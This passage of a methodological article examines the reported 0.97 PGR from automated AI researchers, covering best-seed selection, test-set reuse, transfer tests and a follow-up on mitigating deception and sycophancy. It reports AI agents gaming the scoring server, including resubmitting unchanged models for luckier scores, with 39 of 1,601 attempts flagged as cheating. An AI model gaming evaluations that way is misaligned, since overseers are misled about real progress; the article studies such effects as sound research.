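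- the individual answers to the test questions, so that others can recalculate all of this for a different claim

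## A worked case: the 0.97 reported for automated researchers

In April 2026, Anthropic reported a PGR of 0.97 from an experiment in which AI agents devised the training methods. The agents worked with one weak supervisor, one strong student and one dataset, so the result may not generalise to other models or datasets.

Wen and colleagues had nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 try to raise PGR. Each agent proposed methods, ran experiments and analysed the results in its own sandbox, and shared its findings and code with the others. The supervisor was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat and the student was Qwen3-4B-Base. This pair had a large performance gap, and each fine-tuning run took less than two hours.

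The models had to predict which of two chatbot replies was better. The training questions and part of the test came from HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, two collections of rated replies. The rest of the test came from RM-Bench and RewardBench 2, to check that a method still worked on somewhat different data. Two of the human researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers and reached a PGR of 0.23. The nine agents reached 0.97 in five more days, working 800 hours in total at a cost of about $18,000.

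The experimenters removed all the correct answers from the sandboxes. The agents could send their students' predictions to a server as often as they liked, and it returned a PGR each time. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this in effect turned the test set into a validation set, which researchers use to choose a method rather than to measure how well the chosen method performs.

### What the design can estimate

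The object of measurement here is the training method. Its score in the search combines its general quality with how well it suits this supervisor, student and dataset.

| Source of variation in PGR | Can the experiment estimate it? |
|---|---|
| Methods, with this supervisor, student and dataset | Yes |
| Training runs of one method | Yes, from all its runs and not only the best |
| Test questions | Yes, from the answers to individual questions |
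| Method by supervisor | No, there was only one supervisor |
| Method by student | No, there was only one student in the search |
| Method by dataset | Only roughly, from later tests on two other datasets |
| Whole searches | No, each version of the search had one team |

The agents' logs record failed attempts as well as successes, so they may already contain enough repeated runs to estimate the variation between runs.

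The last row matters for claims about the agents rather than their methods. Wen and colleagues suggested a different starting direction to each of the nine agents. A second team of agents, which got no suggestions, made less progress. Anthropic puts that team's PGR at almost triple the human baseline, or a little under 0.7. With only one team of each kind, we can't tell how much the results would have differed between two searches with the same setup.

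### Picking the best run

Wen and colleagues report that agents tried many random seeds and kept the best-scoring model. In an extreme case, an agent used that model to train the next generation and repeated the process.

The best of several runs will usually score above the method's average, even if the runs differ only by chance. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) gives the expected lead for normally distributed scores as 1.03 standard deviations for the best of 4 runs and 1.77 for the best of 16. Suppose a method's PGR has a standard deviation of 0.12 between runs. The best of 16 runs would then score about 0.21 above the average, so if the average were 0.76, the best run would typically reach 0.97.

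The real standard deviation could be very different. In Cui and colleagues' experiments, it was 0.026 on one task and 0.715 on another, which would give leads of 0.05 and 1.27. With a standard deviation of 0.12, picking the best seed once can't explain the whole rise of 0.74, from 0.23 to 0.97, because even the best of 1,000 equally good runs would score about 0.39 above the average. An agent that repeats the selection over several generations could gain more.

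When the candidates are different methods, part of the winner's lead is real. If their true PGRs have a standard deviation of *s* and the chance errors have a standard deviation of *e*, Hu and Tang's model gives an expected overstatement of

$$\frac{e^2}{\sqrt{s^2+e^2}}\,\kappa_K$$

where $\kappa_K$ is the expected lead of the best of *K* candidates in standard deviations. With 16 candidates and an *e* of 0.12, the overstatement is 0.21 if all the methods are equally good, 0.15 if *s* is also 0.12, and 0.09 if *s* is 0.24.

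A run can be lucky in two ways. Its student may be better than the method usually produces, or it may happen to suit the test questions. Testing on new questions removes only the second kind of luck, so to measure the method, experimenters also have to train new students with new seeds. If the two kinds of luck contribute equally to the variance, the best of 16 students would keep half of its 0.21 lead on new questions, but newly trained students would on average have no lead.

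Picking seeds by test score also changes what PGR measures. Every score from the server depends on the correct answers, so part of the chosen student's PGR comes from those answers rather than from weak supervision.

Averaging over seeds doesn't have this problem. One of the agents' methods, with a PGR of 0.93, trains 16 students and combines their predictions after discarding outliers, which should make the result steadier. But averaging usually helps models trained on correct labels too, so a fair ceiling for this method would also combine 16 models.

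The agents gamed the score in other ways as well, and Anthropic disqualified the entries it detected.

### Reusing a test set

Hu and Tang measured how much reusing a test can exaggerate progress. In each round of their experiments, a Qwen model wrote four new versions of its own instructions and kept the best one if it beat the current version. With the same 16 questions in every round, the final score was 13 to 20 points higher than accuracy on 600 unused questions. With 256 questions, it was 1 to 5 points higher.

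An exaggerated gain can still be partly real. GEPA, a program that optimises instructions, reported a gain of 38.8 points on one task with 16 validation questions, but its gain on unused questions was 19.2 points.

*AIRA_2* (2026), a paper about AI research agents, warns that weaker solutions can survive a search because of lucky seeds. It cites experiments on MLE-bench, a set of machine-learning competitions. Choosing the final submission by test score instead of validation score raised the share of medals by 9 to 13 percentage points, so choosing by validation score had often led to the wrong submission.

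Other evidence suggests that reuse can be fairly harmless. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026), Claude agents developed models for eight tasks, with up to several hundred attempts per task. When the agents saw only their validation scores, those scores stayed close to the scores on separate data. The validation sets were large, with at least 5,000 examples each. When the agents could see the validation examples and were told to maximise the score at all costs, 38 of 102 saved models scored more than 10 per cent better on the validation data than on separate data.

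Anthropic's experiment falls somewhere between these two conditions. The agents officially received only scores, but some of them worked hard to exploit those scores. PGR also magnifies any overstatement of accuracy, because it divides by the gap.

Giving agents less feedback may be a precaution that does little harm to their performance. In another of Bertran and colleagues' experiments, the agents learned only whether each model beat the previous best, and they did at least as well on all eight tasks as with fuller feedback. In the Anthropic experiment, Wen and colleagues found that limiting submissions suppressed gaming only when the limit was very strict, such as about 10 submissions in hundreds of hours of searching.

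Bertran and colleagues also tested whether a fresh agent could reproduce a result from a short description of the method and the training data, without any validation scores. With descriptions of at most 128 tokens (roughly 100 words), the fresh agents matched none of the 38 overfitted models and 58 of the other 64. The same test would suit the method that scored 0.97. Wen and colleagues report that late in the search, PGR kept rising while the agents' methods stopped getting more complex, which is some evidence against overfitting. However, picking a luckier seed also raises the score without making a method more complex.

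### Transfer to other data and models

To test whether the methods worked on other tasks, Wen and colleagues applied two of them to judging solutions to mathematics and coding problems. They adjusted settings for the new data but kept the methods the same. The best method had a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code. The other reached 0.75 on mathematics but made results on code worse. This second method relied heavily on the untrained student's own predictions, which were much weaker on code than on mathematics.

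These results suggest an interaction between method and dataset, since the best method led the human-tuned baseline by 0.74 on chat but only about 0.24 on code. The 0.94 on mathematics is better evidence than the 0.97 in one respect, because a run that was lucky on the chat test has no advantage on mathematics questions, but adjusting the settings may have reintroduced some selection. The tests also don't show how the methods would do with a different supervisor or student.

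A trial on Claude Sonnet 4 changed the student, the preference data and the training system at once. The gain of 0.5 points was within the noise. According to Wen and colleagues, the trial used a method that had a PGR of 0.78 in the original search. Anthropic's summary and The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* instead describe that method as the agents' most effective. If Wen and colleagues are right, the trial is not direct evidence about the method that scored 0.97.

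The method in the trial uses the untrained student's preferences between replies to help correct the supervisor's labels. On the production data, those preferences were too weak to correct much. Wen and colleagues suspect they elicited the preferences poorly, because they only had the model choose A or B in a single token, without reasoning first. Their more general explanation is that agents tend to exploit features of the particular models and datasets they work with. In the variance model, these effects are interactions of the method with the student and the dataset.

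Wen and colleagues still regard the result as progress. The best method transferred to two new kinds of data, the search was cheap, and agents succeeded with ideas that the researchers had expected to fail. Anthropic argues that many cheap experiments may make up for poor judgement about which ideas to try, so designing good evaluations could become the bottleneck. It adds that the experiment does not make Claude a general-purpose alignment scientist, because the researchers deliberately chose a problem with a single objective score.

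The transfer results suggest that the improvement wasn't all luck or overfitting, but they don't support 0.97 as an estimate of how much of the gap the method would recover elsewhere.

### A different measure in the follow-up

In August 2026, a follow-up replaced both the task and the measure. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had teams of five Claude agents look for ways to reduce ten problems, such as deception and sycophancy, in small open models. On each benchmark, the measure was the share of the gap to a perfect score that training closed:

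$$\frac{\text{trained score} - \text{untrained score}}{1 - \text{untrained score}}$$

This measure needs no supervisor or ceiling model, so it avoids the chance errors in their scores. For each problem, the agents tried to raise the geometric mean of this share over three to five benchmarks. Shares of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 have an ordinary mean of 0.63 but a geometric mean of 0.43. A single benchmark with no improvement reduces the score to zero, so a method can't score well by improving results on only one benchmark.

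The tests of generalisation were also stricter. For each problem, the experimenters held back one benchmark from the agents and used it to choose among the leading methods. They then tested the chosen method with Petri, which had played no part in the choice. Petri puts a model through simulated adversarial conversations. They also tried the method on models up to 4.7 times larger. The best methods closed between 26 and 96 per cent of the gap on the benchmarks that the agents had optimised. Models trained with these methods also did better than the untrained models in nearly all the Petri tests.

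An earlier version, Chen, Wen and Kirchner's *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, shows why several benchmarks are needed. One team optimised for a single benchmark of prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in the data it processes. The winning method closed 70.9 per cent of the gap on that benchmark, 69.4 per cent on a second and only 2.0 per cent on a third. On a fourth, it did worse than the untrained model.

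The winners were still selected partly by luck, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that each winner's score is too high because it is the best of roughly 150. They flagged 39 of 1,601 attempts as cheating, and 26 of those involved resubmitting an unchanged model in the hope of a luckier score. In the deception tests, the winner did no better in the Petri conversations than a method from the middle of the leaderboard. Luck in the leaderboard scores could be part of the reason, though there may also have been little more to learn from the benchmarks.

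The follow-up also repeated some of the searches. On deception, the main run closed 82 per cent of the gap, and Anthropic reports an average of 85 per cent over several runs. On resistance to jailbreaks (prompts meant to get around a model's safety training), seven teams whose agents each had a different human idea did no better than seven teams without human ideas. The April finding that different starting directions help may therefore not apply to other tasks, or it may have been partly chance.

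### A crossed experiment for the 0.97

Experimenters could test how far the 0.97 generalises by comparing four methods: plain fine-tuning, the best human-tuned method, the method that scored 0.97 and the method tried on Sonnet 4. They would apply every method to the same four supervisors, three students and six datasets. The supervisors and students should come from several model families, and the datasets should be ones the agents never used.

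One run per combination requires training 288 students. Repeating 36 combinations with new seeds, to estimate the chance variation between runs, adds 36 runs. Training each ceiling model three times for every student and dataset adds 54, for a total of 378. If every run were as quick as those in the original experiment, this would take less than 760 hours of training. Larger students would take longer, and a method that combines 16 models would need 16 times as many runs. A D-study based on a small pilot could show where fewer runs would be enough.

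The experimenters should fix the code and seeds in advance. They could still tune settings with the supervisor's labels, but no one should see a test score until every student has finished training. They would then model the supervisor, student and ceiling scores together and calculate PGR at the end.

If the 0.97 method led by a similar margin in most combinations, its advantage would be general. If it led only with Qwen students, that would be an interaction between method and student, and the method would need retesting on each new model family. Three students would give only a rough estimate of that interaction, but a failure as clear as the second method's on code would still be obvious.

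Showing that AI agents can reliably find such methods would take a different experiment, because each search would count as only one observation. Experimenters would have to repeat the whole search with different supervisors, students and datasets, and score the best method from each search once on unused data. At $18,000 each, five searches would cost about $90,000.
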